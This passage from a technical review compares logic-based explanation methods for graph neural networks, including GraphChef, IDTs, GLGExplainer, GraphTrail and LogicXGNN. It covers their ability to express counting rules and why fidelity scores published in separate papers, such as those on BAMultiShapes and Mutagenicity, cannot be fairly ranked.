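The criticism is right about methods that look for subgraphs. Every connected graph with more than 12 nodes contains at least one of the 1,301 possible trees with exactly 13 nodes. A formula over subgraphs could therefore express the rule "more than 12 nodes" by listing all 1,301 trees, but readers would not recognise it as a rule about size.

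GraphTrail and LogicXGNN cannot express a GNN's rule if it separates certain graphs, such as a ring of 12 carbon atoms and a ring of 13. For a three-layer network, every atom in both rings has the same computation tree, and its surroundings within three steps are a chain of seven atoms. Both methods record only which patterns occur, so they must give the two rings the same class. A GIN that sums its node vectors can tell the rings apart because it adds up 12 identical vectors for one and 13 for the other.

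The criticism is wrong about GraphChef, whose decoder counts the nodes in each state. Pluska and colleagues themselves describe GraphChef as message passing between nodes with categorical states.

A weaker version of the criticism holds. If every layer splits the atoms between two states, the decoder has no feature for the total number of atoms, so it needs a series of about two dozen tests to check whether the two counts add up to more than 12. IDTs avoid this problem because they always include a property that is true of every node. It is also unclear whether GraphChef would find the size rule for AIDS, since Müller and colleagues did not use that dataset.

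### Other kinds of rules

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues search a network's hidden layers for activation rules, which are sets of units that tend to be active together. They then describe the matching nodes using readable features. This can show what individual layers respond to, but it doesn't produce a classifier that a person can run by hand.

Köhler and Heindorf (2024) explain GNNs with description logic, a family of languages for defining classes of objects by their properties and relations. According to Pluska and colleagues, this method treats the network as a black box and has no counting quantifiers, so it could express that an atom has an oxygen neighbour, but not that it has at least three.

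*On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, 2025) presents a logic layer that can either approximate a trained GNN or form part of a self-explainable one.

### The methods side by side

| | GraphChef | IDTs | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains an ordinary trained network | No, needs a dish network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information from the network | States after every layer | Vectors after every layer | Predictions, and whatever PGExplainer uses | Last-layer vectors and predictions | Last-layer vectors and predictions |
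| Counts how often a pattern occurs in a graph | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can state "more than 12 nodes" | Yes, when classifying graphs | Yes | Not in practice | No | No |
| Shows intermediate steps | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Size of the rules | 5 to 91 tests on average, depending on the dataset | From one test to more than ten trees | 2 to 6 concepts | Formula over up to about 50 computation trees | 7 tests on BBBP and 17 on BAMultiShapes, plus a description of each concept |
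| How fidelity is measured | Not reported | Share of matching predictions | Share of matching predictions, using concepts | Share of matching predictions, using computation trees | Weighted share of matching predictions, using concepts as shown |

The sizes of these explanations aren't directly comparable, because one concept in LogicXGNN can stand for a neighbourhood of many atoms with its own feature tests, while one test in a GraphChef tree is a single comparison. A formula with two concepts, such as GLGExplainer's for Mutagenicity, is much easier to remember than a recipe with 91 tests, but the formula leaves out every other reason a compound might be mutagenic.

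The choice of method also depends on the user's purpose. GLGExplainer, GraphTrail and LogicXGNN can identify a familiar structure such as a nitro group, which a chemist may find more useful than a description such as "a node with more neighbours in state 1 than in state 3". But they can't describe a network whose predictions depend on how many such structures a molecule has.

### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

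Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares GraphChef or IDTs with GLGExplainer, GraphTrail or LogicXGNN. Armgaan and colleagues leave out GraphChef because it makes its own predictions instead of explaining a black box, and *LogicXGNN* excludes self-explainable networks for the same reason. Pluska and colleagues compare their trees only with the graph neural networks and with other versions of IDTs.

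It is tempting to compare the scores from separate papers, and BAMultiShapes shows what goes wrong. Three of the methods have published fidelities to a GCN on this dataset:

| Method | Fidelity to the GCN | Accuracy of that GCN |
|---|---|---|
| IDT | 99% | 99% |
| LogicXGNN | 83% | 81% |
| GraphTrail | 81% | 83% |

The IDT imitates a network that has learned the labels almost perfectly, so any rule that gets the labels right will also match the network on almost every graph. The other two methods imitate networks that misclassify nearly a fifth of the graphs, and those mistakes may follow no simple rule. The gap between 99% and 83% could come entirely from this difference between the networks.

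High fidelity can also mean little when the network itself is inaccurate. GraphTrail and LogicXGNN both reach 100% fidelity on BAMultiShapes when they explain a graph attention network, which weights neighbours by learned importance, but this network is only about 50% accurate in both papers. It probably puts every graph in the same class, in which case a formula that is always true would match it perfectly.

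The same method gets very different scores in different papers. On BAMultiShapes, GLGExplainer's fidelity is 96% in its own paper, 48% in GraphTrail's and 58% in LogicXGNN's, all measured over concepts. On Mutagenicity, the figures are 81%, 62% and 62%. Armgaan and colleagues attribute the drop on Mutagenicity to leakage. They found that the PGExplainer code GLGExplainer relied on excludes graphs without nitro or amine groups from the training set, which steers the explanations towards those groups. When they included all the graphs, the scores fell.

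*LogicXGNN* describes its reproduction as closely matching the original results, but 58% is far below 96%. It also reports that explanations vary a lot between runs and that the GLGExplainer team confirmed they had trouble reproducing their own results consistently.

A fair comparison would give IDTs, GraphTrail and LogicXGNN the same trained network and test graphs, with a tree trained only on the true labels as a baseline. GraphChef could not explain that network, but its recipes could be used to test the other methods. They would treat a finished recipe as the black box to explain, so the true rule would be known. For example, the REDDIT-BINARY recipe requires at least 15 users in a certain state, so it could be used to test how closely a method that cannot count can approximate a rule that depends on counting.
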